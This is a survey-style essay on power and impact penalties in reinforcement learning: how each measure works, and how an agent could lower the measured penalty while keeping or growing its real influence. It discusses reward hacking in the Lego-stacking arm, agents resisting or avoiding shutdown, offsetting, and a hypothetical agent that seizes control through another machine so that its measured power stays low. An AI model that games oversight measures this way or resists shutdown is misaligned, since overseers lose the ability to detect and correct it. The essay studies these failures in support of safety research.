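# Specification gaming of power-seeking penalties in reinforcement learning

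## Power-seeking, penalties and specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some researchers expect that very capable programs trained this way would tend to gather power, because power helps with nearly any task. One proposed remedy is a power penalty, in which the designer picks a measurable stand-in for the program's power and subtracts from the reward when that measure changes or rises. But the program may learn to keep the measure low while staying able to do as much as before, or more. That would be specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. Many researchers call this reward hacking.

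### Reinforcement learning in one small room

For example, a robot might have to carry a box across a room that is a grid, four squares long and two squares wide. The robot starts at one end of a row and must deliver the box to the other end of the same row. A vase stands on the third square of that row.

The learner is the agent, and everything around it is the environment. A state is a full description of the situation, which in this room means where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action, either moving to a neighbouring square or doing nothing (the no-op). The environment then passes into a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Here the reward is 1 for delivering the box and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training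 changes the policy to increase the total reward.

Later rewards count for less. The designer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking straight down the row delivers the box on the third move, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The detour through the other row takes five moves and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onward. It depends on the policy, so researchers often use the optimal value, the highest that any policy could reach. For the starting square, the optimal value is 0.81. The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. From the start, stepping forward has a Q-value of 0.81, stepping sideways into the other row about 0.66, and the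 no-op about 0.73, since waiting one step multiplies the later reward by 0.9. A common training method, Q-learning, estimates Q-values from experience, and the trained agent then takes whichever action has the highest one. This robot therefore walks through the vase, since its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks.

Values computed for goals the agent doesn't have can also serve as a record of what it is still able to do. If the room stays the same but a different reward function rewards bringing the vase to the door, the same states have different values. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses "attainable utility" to mean the best value the agent could get from a state under a given reward function. Once the vase is broken, the attainable utility for carrying it to the door drops to zero because the agent can no longer do so.

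### Why almost any goal favours power

The informal argument goes back to Omohundro (2008), who asked what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He argued that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this without any desire to dominate. Omohundro (2016) later argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

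The box robot is in the same position. If somebody can switch it off by the door, being switched off has a value of zero under every reward function that gives reward for something the robot has to do. A key to the next room helps with many goals and hinders few, since the robot can always leave the door shut. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of the things on the usual list (survival, resources, information, improving one's own abilities, keeping options open) count as forms of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, similarly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which money increases and physical restraint reduces. They also prove a version of the argument for idealised agents in certain environments.

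How much follows from this is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. The standard statement of the argument conflates the two. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Tarsney finds some truth in the argument but also thinks it can predict only so much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without first knowing what the agent wants. He considers the prediction firmer for agents with a real chance at absolute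 or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection seems right about the inference. It is less reassuring about an agent like the box robot, which is rewarded for only one thing and so has no competing goal to restrain it. A designer can have reason to penalize power without accepting the catastrophic version of the claim. It is enough that extra power often helps with the task, so that training may well reward an agent for acquiring it.

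### Penalising change without a list of harms

A negative reward for breaking the vase prevents only that one side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer can't list every such harm in advance. A reward function that includes only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives all the others zero value, so the agent will disrupt them for even a tiny gain on the task. Turner gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge as it crosses the room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards.

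Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into two parts. Designers usually get the part about the task roughly right, since the task is what they were thinking about. The other part concerns how the agent should treat the rest of the environment, and it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. A penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for this second part, because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to make things worse than better.

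Amodei and colleagues then extend the idea from what the agent does to what it could easily do, which they call penalising influence. For example, they would want a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to use any water inside. The power penalty comes from this idea, and its attraction is that the designer doesn't have to say which things matter. Turner hopes that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has managed to specify it.

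Most of these proposals share a form, which Lindner and colleagues write in essence as

R(sₜ) = R_task(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t and R_task is the reward that the designer specified. The baseline bₜ is a comparison state, such as the room as it was at the start or as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures the distance between sₜ and bₜ, and the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that distance counts against the task reward.

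In the room with the vase, let d be 1 on the step when the vase breaks and 0 on every other step. The vase breaks on the second move, so the straight route is now worth 0.81 − 0.9λ, while the detour is still worth about 0.66. When λ is above roughly 0.17, the robot takes the detour. If a cupboard blocks the detour, the robot will still deliver the box by the straight route, breaking the vase, as long as λ is below 0.9, but above 0.9 it does better to stand still.

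Penalties are deliberately designed to be traded off against task reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that has a vase on its shortest path with an agent whose task is to make an omelette. By default, both would break something irreversibly, but the first can avoid the vase, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it, whereas a penalty allows it if the task reward is large enough.

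A power penalty uses the same formula, but d measures changes in the agent's abilities rather than in objects such as vases. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, adds up how much an action changes the agent's Q-values for a set of auxiliary reward functions, compared with the no-op.

### The robot that flipped the block

The definition of specification gaming above follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. The post illustrates the definition with a simulated robot arm from an earlier DeepMind project, described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The arm's task was to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another.

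The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In one design the arm got 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height above the table, because they reasoned that a brick could only be up there if the arm was holding it. While working out these rewards, they found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead, and they traced this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to the DeepMind post, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

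On this account, the reward for stacking was fine, and the fault lay in an auxiliary reward that the designers had added to steer how the arm did its task. A power penalty is also an auxiliary term, computed from a quantity that a designer chose to measure. The grasping reward adds to the agent's total and a penalty subtracts from it, but training pushes towards a higher total either way, so avoiding a penalty helps the agent just as gaining a bonus does. Krakovna and colleagues count auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification, and they blame such behaviour on the specification rather than on the learning algorithm, which has done its job well if it finds the flip. Turner saw the same danger for penalties, and one of the requirements he sets for his method is that the agent should have no incentive to "artificially reduce the measured penalty".

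### Proxy, influence and harm

Determining when an agent has gamed a power penalty requires distinguishing three quantities that people ordinarily lump together as "impact". The proxy is the number used to compute the penalty. Real influence is what the agent can bring about in the world, directly or through other things such as a machine it has started, regardless of what the penalty measures. Harm is damage to what people care about.

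An agent games a power penalty when the penalty's proxy for power falls but the agent's real influence does not. It also games the penalty when the proxy stays flat while its influence grows, because it avoids a penalty it should have received.

Suppose a penalty counts the squares of a building that a robot can reach within ten moves. The robot can lower the count by waiting in a far corner, even though it can still reach the whole building with a few more moves. Amodei and colleagues give a more dramatic example of a mismatch between measured and actual power. Their example concerns empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has only one bit of empowerment from that choice, despite its enormous influence. Such a mismatch becomes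 specification gaming when an agent's behaviour exploits it to lower the penalty.

Influence is also an imperfect measure of harm. The robot with the bucket has the power to ruin the electronics but may never spill any water, while a robot with very little power can break a vase. Lindner and colleagues stress that an agent's effects can be neutral or even good. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects themselves as only a proxy for harm to others, since there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A penalty based on even a perfect measure of influence would therefore penalize an agent for gaining the means to help and fail to deter small damage.

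Amodei and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent with a naive penalty on empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. This lowers the proxy and also slightly lowers the agent's real influence, because the agent has one fewer option. The penalty is bad because it encourages harm, but the agent hasn't gamed it in the sense used here, since it really did give up some power.

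### What theorems, experiments and case reports can establish

A theorem, or a loophole worked out on paper, shows that a policy exists which incurs little penalty and keeps its influence, but not whether training would find that policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their proofs on power-seeking, which concern optimal policies, and leave the extension to learned, real-world policies to future work.

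An experiment can show that a trained agent finds the loophole in a particular environment, with a particular learning method and value of λ. Failure to find it is much less informative. The DeepMind post on specification gaming points out that a very good algorithm may reach an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so a small agent may miss the loophole only because it is small. Tests also cover only the loopholes that somebody has thought of. In their 2018 work on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues built toy environments around particular bad incentives they had in mind, and they acknowledge that there may be others they haven't considered.

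A case report shows that something has happened once. Popov and colleagues describe the flipped brick in part of one sentence and show it in a video clip, but they don't report how many of their agents did it. The DeepMind researchers had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, enough to show that it has happened repeatedly. The collection can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because nobody collects the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The Lego arm also had no power penalty, so its case shows that a trained agent can exploit a badly measured auxiliary reward but is relevant to power penalties only by analogy.

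## How power and influence are turned into numbers

A power penalty needs a number that a computer can calculate. Four such numbers recur in the literature: empowerment, relative reachability, attainable utility and POWER. All four start from the idea that an agent's situation affects how much it can do. For example, an agent in a locked room can do more if it has the key. Each of the four fails to match real influence in some cases.

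### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions show up in what happens next. Suppose an observer sees only the later state and tries to work out what the agent did. If each action leads to a different state, the observer can always tell. If every action leads to the same state, the observer learns nothing. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the later state S′ carries about the action A, and empowerment is the largest value it can take:

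E(s) = max I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions available in s, and A can be a single action or a sequence. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

In the room with the vase, a robot in an empty corner can stay put or move to either of two squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. One square along, it can stay put or move to any of three squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In five steps from the corner, the robot can reach any of 15 states, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. The vase is whole in seven of these states and broken in eight, because the robot can't stand on the vase's square while the vase is whole. A key to the next room would raise the robot's empowerment further. Amodei and colleagues note that researchers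 usually reward empowerment rather than penalise it, and that agents with this reward learn to avoid walls and pick up keys.

Their main objection is that empowerment measures how precisely the agent controls its environment, not how much the agent affects it, so the button that cuts the power to a million houses scores only one bit. The opposite error arises if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does. The notes are part of the state, so every action leads to a different state and empowerment is at its maximum, even if the agent affects nothing else. With 64 possible actions, empowerment is six bits, six times the button's score. Taken literally, the penalty would give the agent a reason to get rid of the note-taker.

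The small room makes it easy to check the example of an agent that breaks a vase to remove its own option of breaking it. Breaking the vase leaves only eight reachable states, so long-run empowerment falls from 3.9 bits to 3.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. If the robot gets an extra action that moves it two squares at once, its one-step empowerment in the corner rises from 1.6 bits to 2, although it could already reach that square in two steps. The definition also doesn't fix the number of steps, which matters just as much, as the gap between 1.6 and 3.9 bits for the same corner shows.

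A designer might instead penalise only a fall in empowerment compared with the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) concludes that this version would miss some side effects. One reason is that empowerment is a single total, so gains can cancel losses. If a robot breaks the vase but also opens a door to new squares, it may have as many reachable states as before, and then the penalty is zero.

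### Relative reachability

A designer can avoid this cancelling by looking at the states one at a time. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum runs over policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is simply the probability that the agent gets there at all.

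The obvious penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ), which grows as the baseline state gets harder to return to. Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room in which a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner permanently. Pushing it to the right is better because the agent can push it back, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting position. Both moves incur the full penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the better one.

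Relative reachability therefore averages the loss over all states:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum is over every state s. In the room with one vase, with γᵣ set to 1, breaking the vase makes 7 of the 15 states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 7/15, or about 0.47. If a second vase stands next to the start, in the other row, there are 28 states. The penalty is then 13/28 (0.46) for breaking one vase and 20/28 (0.71) for breaking both, so it grows with the damage.

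This is a sensible measure of side effects but an incomplete measure of power, because the "max(…, 0)" in the formula turns every gain into zero. A robot that picks up the key to the whole building, and loses nothing by doing so, receives no penalty. The average also gives every state the same weight, whether the state differs from its neighbour by one square in the robot's position or by a blackout.

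### Attainable utility and the survival reward

Attainable utility preservation replaces "can the agent reach this state?" with "how much reward could the agent get under this reward function?" The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, each with its own Q-values Qᵢ. For an action a in state s, the penalty and the full reward in *Conservative Agency* are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

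Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary reward functions and the robot's Q-value for doing nothing is 0.5 under each. An action that raises one Q-value to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4 has a penalty of 0.2 and a scale of 1, so it reduces the robot's reward by 0.2λ.

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by a hundred does not change which behaviour is best under it, but without the division it would make that function's contribution to the penalty a hundred times larger. (If the auxiliary rewards can be negative, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.) The division also gives λ a fairly concrete meaning. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the robot can get no more reward under any auxiliary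 reward function, so the penalty before division equals the scale and the robot loses exactly λ. Finishing a task worth 1 therefore yields 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the robot never finishes.

Turner and colleagues draw the auxiliary functions at random and don't assume that the correct reward function is among them. They rely on abilities being linked. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and damage to a versatile machine hinders everything the machine can make. Whether this works depends on the environment, and Lindner and colleagues point out that somebody still has to specify which tasks the agent might face in future. If the agent acquires an ability that doesn't affect how well it can do on any of the chosen functions, the penalty stays the same.

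The shortest possible set has one member, the survival reward:

R_on(s) = 1 if the agent is on in state s, and 0 if it is off

One auxiliary reward function gives the agent 1 for each time step it is on. Its attainable utility is the discounted time the agent could stay on if it had no other goal, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. This is a rough proxy for power because an agent that is off can't do anything, and because every way of resisting shutdown, from hiding to disabling a switch, raises the same number. But if nobody was going to turn the agent off, the number is already 10, and no amount of money, keys or spare machines will raise it.

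*Conservative Agency* gives an example in which even resisting shutdown incurs only a small penalty. A robot shuts off permanently unless it disables its off-switch on one of its first two steps. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch on the first step, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ = 0.996 used in their experiments. (With the reward as they define it, even the 1 looks too high, since the robot is on during both steps whatever it does.) The penalty is small because Q(s, no-op) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally for the auxiliary reward, which here means disabling the switch on the second step. The penalty therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later.

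### One family of penalties

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility share a form:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is the value of state s under x, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty.

| Measure | Sources of value | Value of a state | Weight | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state | How easily the agent can reach that state | 1 / number of states | The difference if it is a loss, otherwise 0 |
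| Attainable utility | Chosen reward functions | The most reward the agent could get | 1 / number of reward functions | Absolute value |
| Survival reward | One reward function, 1 while on | Discounted time the agent could stay on | 1 | Absolute value |

The measures in the first two rows are closely related. If a reward function gives 1 for a single state and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can collect that reward only once per episode, the attainable utility for this function is the reachability of the state. The choice of f is separate from the rest, so a designer could also count gains in reachability or only losses in attainable utility. The version in *Conservative Agency* differs slightly because it uses the Q-values of actions and divides by the scale rather than by the number of functions.

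Empowerment doesn't belong to this family because it is a single number, with no separate values to subtract one by one. The effect of a new door can therefore cancel out the effect of a broken vase in an empowerment penalty, but not in a relative reachability penalty.

### POWER

The definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, becomes a formula once there is a probability distribution D over reward functions. Turner and colleagues take the average, over that distribution, of the best value the agent could get:

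POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under a reward function R drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for currently being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the discounted total into something like an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that can only stay where it is has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can also move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can reach any of n states in one step, counting its current state, and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Going from one option to two therefore adds 0.17, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than 0.01. With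 rewards distributed this way, a penalty on POWER would barely increase when an already powerful agent gained ten times as many options.

POWER also averages over goals before states are compared, so gains and losses can cancel out. The action above, which raises one attainable utility by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, receives a penalty of 0.2λ under attainable utility preservation. If those were the only two goals and equally likely, the action would leave the average unchanged. Whether an agent should be free to swap one ability for another depends on which abilities they are, and the average does not show this.

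### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems concern an agent's choice between paths. Suppose that going left takes the agent to a place A, where it stays forever, and going right lets it choose between B and C, where it would also stay forever. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. Going left is better in the two that give A the largest reward, and going right is better in the other four.

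Turner and colleagues generalise this count. They call the set of all such reassignments of a reward function its orbit, and a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as it is false for. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every reward function for which left is better into one for which right is better, and never turns two into the same one. Right is therefore better at least as often as left in every orbit. The proof requires only that the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, so it works for environments of any finite size.

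Under some conditions on the environment, an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER, whatever the discount factor. For agents that maximise average reward, optimal behaviour tends to end in the larger set of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. For example, in the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring, going left at one point means immediate death, while other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

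The results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" have limits. The result about average reward covers where agents end up, not the route they take. The paper also gives an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Its claim that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. Turner later extended the results beyond optimal policies to a wide range of other decision procedures and showed that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake.

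### The objection to counting reward functions

The theorems' implications for real systems depend on what "most" means. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count weights every reassignment equally, while in practice people may be more likely to specify some than others. In the fork, right is better in four orders out of six, but if designers nearly always put the largest reward on A, nearly all the agents they build will go left.

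Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical study of AI systems that can only give advice, cites Thorstad and Tarsney for the objection that the theorems get their generality from a prior over reward functions, meaning an assumption about how likely each one is. The theorems hold for every orbit, whatever reward function one starts with, but getting from "most members of the orbit" to "most agents that people will build" requires a prior that the proofs don't supply. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that designers do try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about designers that the mathematics doesn't establish.

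The designer of a penalty only has to worry about one agent, so the penalty doesn't need the claim about most reward functions. A penalty on POWER does still need the prior, D. Turner and colleagues show how much POWER depends on D with an example. If D consists only of a reward for being off, the state with the greatest POWER is the one in which the agent is off. Oberman adds that POWER mixes control with luck, because a state that gives the agent a lot of reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent has no control.

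Oberman instead calls one state at least as powerful as another only if the agent can do at least as well from it under every possible utility function. This needs no prior, but it leaves many pairs of states unranked. For example, a rich, housebound person can do things that a poor, mobile person can't, and vice versa. Measures that respect this ordering agree on the pairs it ranks and can disagree only on the rest. A power penalty is therefore vulnerable on the unranked pairs, where the comparison depends on weights the designer chose. An agent can lower its measured power by giving up an ability with a large weight for one with a small weight.

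### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The robot has two equally short routes to its goal, one of which knocks the dish off the belt. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, a penalty with this baseline favours interference, in which the robot takes that route and stops the customer from eating. By the same logic, if the penalty counts changes in the robot's ability to pursue goals, the robot has a reason to stop a person who is coming to switch it off.

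The inaction baseline compares the present with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in both, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But this baseline can lead the robot to undo its own task. For example, a robot may earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so every later moment with the vase intact counts as a deviation and is penalized. The robot therefore does best if it lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Lindner and colleagues attribute offsetting to designers rewarding the completion of a task but not its consequences, which are usually the reason people want the task done.

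At every step, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The robot is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it. However, a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating the agent doing nothing for many steps from each of the two states and comparing the results. *Conservative Agency* compares the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later moments. Rollouts also fix the off-switch example, because a robot that keeps doing nothing does get switched off.

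Rollouts don't fix every problem. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that leaves the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. This baseline therefore removes the incentive for useful offsetting as well as harmful offsetting. One suggested fix is to keep the inaction baseline and also reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done, but this gives the agent a continuing reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

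Doing nothing can also be harmful. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway. Where small disturbances spread, as they do in weather, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction, so a penalty on that difference either stops the agent from acting or has to be so weak that it prevents little.

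The stepwise baseline moves with the agent, so each new comparison already includes any power the agent gained earlier. A robot that takes a key is penalized once, when it takes it, and can then keep the key indefinitely without further penalty.

### Charging for gains, losses or any change

The last choice is the function f. If f penalizes only losses, as in relative reachability, it discourages the agent from breaking vases but doesn't restrain it from gaining power. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would leave it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than shutdown would, so hiding counts as a gain and isn't penalized.

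Attainable utility preservation penalizes any change in what the agent is able to achieve, whether a gain or a loss. It therefore penalizes a robot for staying on if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, and for turning itself off if doing nothing would leave it on. Penalizing only gains would fit the idea of a power penalty more closely, but it would let the agent give up abilities without penalty, for example by breaking a vase.

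When a penalty for any change in ability uses a stepwise baseline, it discourages the robot from returning a key it has taken. The robot is penalised for taking the key, and penalised again if it hands the key back, because its abilities then fall compared with doing nothing.

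## What general theory says about gaming a penalty

A designer might hope to find a proxy that matches real influence better than the four measures above. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out how good that proxy would have to be.

### What an unhackable proxy requires

Write J(π) for the discounted reward that a policy π can expect under a given reward function. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

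J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the total reward under one function and lowers it under the other. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward, but it never ranks the worse policy higher.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner cares about all three equally. The reward the robot gets is a proxy for what the owner wants. If it rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the proxy is unhackable, because the robot can never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms.

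This holds only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0. The owner would prefer the clean kitchen, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count, which is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Stochastic policies fill a solid region in the space of visit counts, so from a point inside the region,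 a small change to the policy can move the visit counts in any direction. Unless two reward functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small move raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It makes no assumption about how the environment works. It still applies when we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain a solid region.

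A power penalty is a proxy for real influence, so it has to meet the same standard. Suppose real influence is also a number attached to each state and action, and neither the total penalty nor the total influence is the same for every policy. Then the penalty must rank all stochastic policies exactly as real influence does, or some change of policy will lower the penalty while raising the influence. The theorem also applies to the whole reward, task and penalty together, compared with the reward the designer would have written if real influence were measurable.

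The result is broad partly because the definition is strict. A tiny misranking counts as much as a disastrous one, and misrankings count even if they involve policies that no training run would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is enough to make the pair hackable.

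Skalse and colleagues state that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The original version fails for a list of two policies, because a second reward function can only rank them the same way as the true reward (which makes it equivalent), the opposite way (hackable), or equally (trivial).

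Even the corrected theorem is little use to the designer of a power penalty. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it constructs that proxy from the true reward function, which here would be a correct measure of influence. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, but with no matching guarantee for finite lists. This result matters for penalties that rely on simulated rollouts, because the simulation is a model that may be wrong.

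### Four plans and no good penalty weight

A single misranking can defeat a penalty at every value of λ. In a hypothetical example, an agent has four plans. In the last one, it sets up another machine that takes control in its place, so its own measured power hardly changes.

| Plan | Task reward | Measured power | Real influence | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
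| Modest work | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 − λ |
| Open seizure of control | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| Seizure through another machine | 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 − 0.5λ |

When λ is below about 0.13, open seizure has the highest reward after the penalty. Between about 0.13 and 18, the disguised seizure has the highest reward, and above 18, waiting does. Modest work is not the best option at any λ, because the disguised seizure has a higher task reward and lower measured power than modest work.

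Without the disguised plan, any λ between about 0.71 and 5 would have made the agent choose modest work. That one plan eliminates the whole useful range because the penalty underestimates the plan's power. A designer who watches only the penalty might not notice the failure, because as λ goes from 0.1 to 1, the agent's measured power drops from 8 to 0.5 while its real influence stays at 8.

A hard limit on measured power does no better. The agent chooses the disguised seizure if the limit is at least 0.5 but below 8, and waits if the limit is below 0.5.

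Lindner and colleagues give a less dramatic example with the same structure. An agent running a chemical plant is rewarded for production, minus λ times the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a small amount of mostly toxic waste, while another produces only harmless waste. With a high λ the plant stands idle, and with a lower one it may release the toxic waste. Changing λ can't fix this because the penalty per kilogram is the same for toxic and harmless waste.

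### Starting high and lowering λ

A natural way to set λ is to start with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. The first plan to score higher than doing nothing is the one with the highest ratio of task reward to penalty. That ratio is 5 for modest work, 1.25 for open seizure and 18 for the disguised seizure.

Turner has proved a condition under which the procedure reaches a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one, with a safety margin. Roughly, catastrophic plans must have a much larger penalty than reasonable ones. For example, suppose task rewards run from 0 to 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the penalty of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in reward by at least 0.3. Then, after a reasonable plan becomes best, λ can fall to a third of its value at that point before a catastrophic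 plan can become best.

Without the disguised plan, lowering λ in the invented example makes the agent switch from waiting to modest work at λ = 5, and from modest work to open seizure at about 0.71, a margin of a factor of seven. The disguised seizure violates Turner's condition because its penalty is only half that of modest work. A designer who gradually lowers λ from a high value will therefore see the agent switch to the disguised seizure first.

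Turner's margin is also relative, so the designer can't use it to decide where to start. A λ that looks high may already be too low. He suggests initially allowing only about as much impact as it takes to make one paperclip, then increasing the allowance by that amount each time. He acknowledges that any estimate of the gap between reasonable and catastrophic plans will still depend on informal reasoning.

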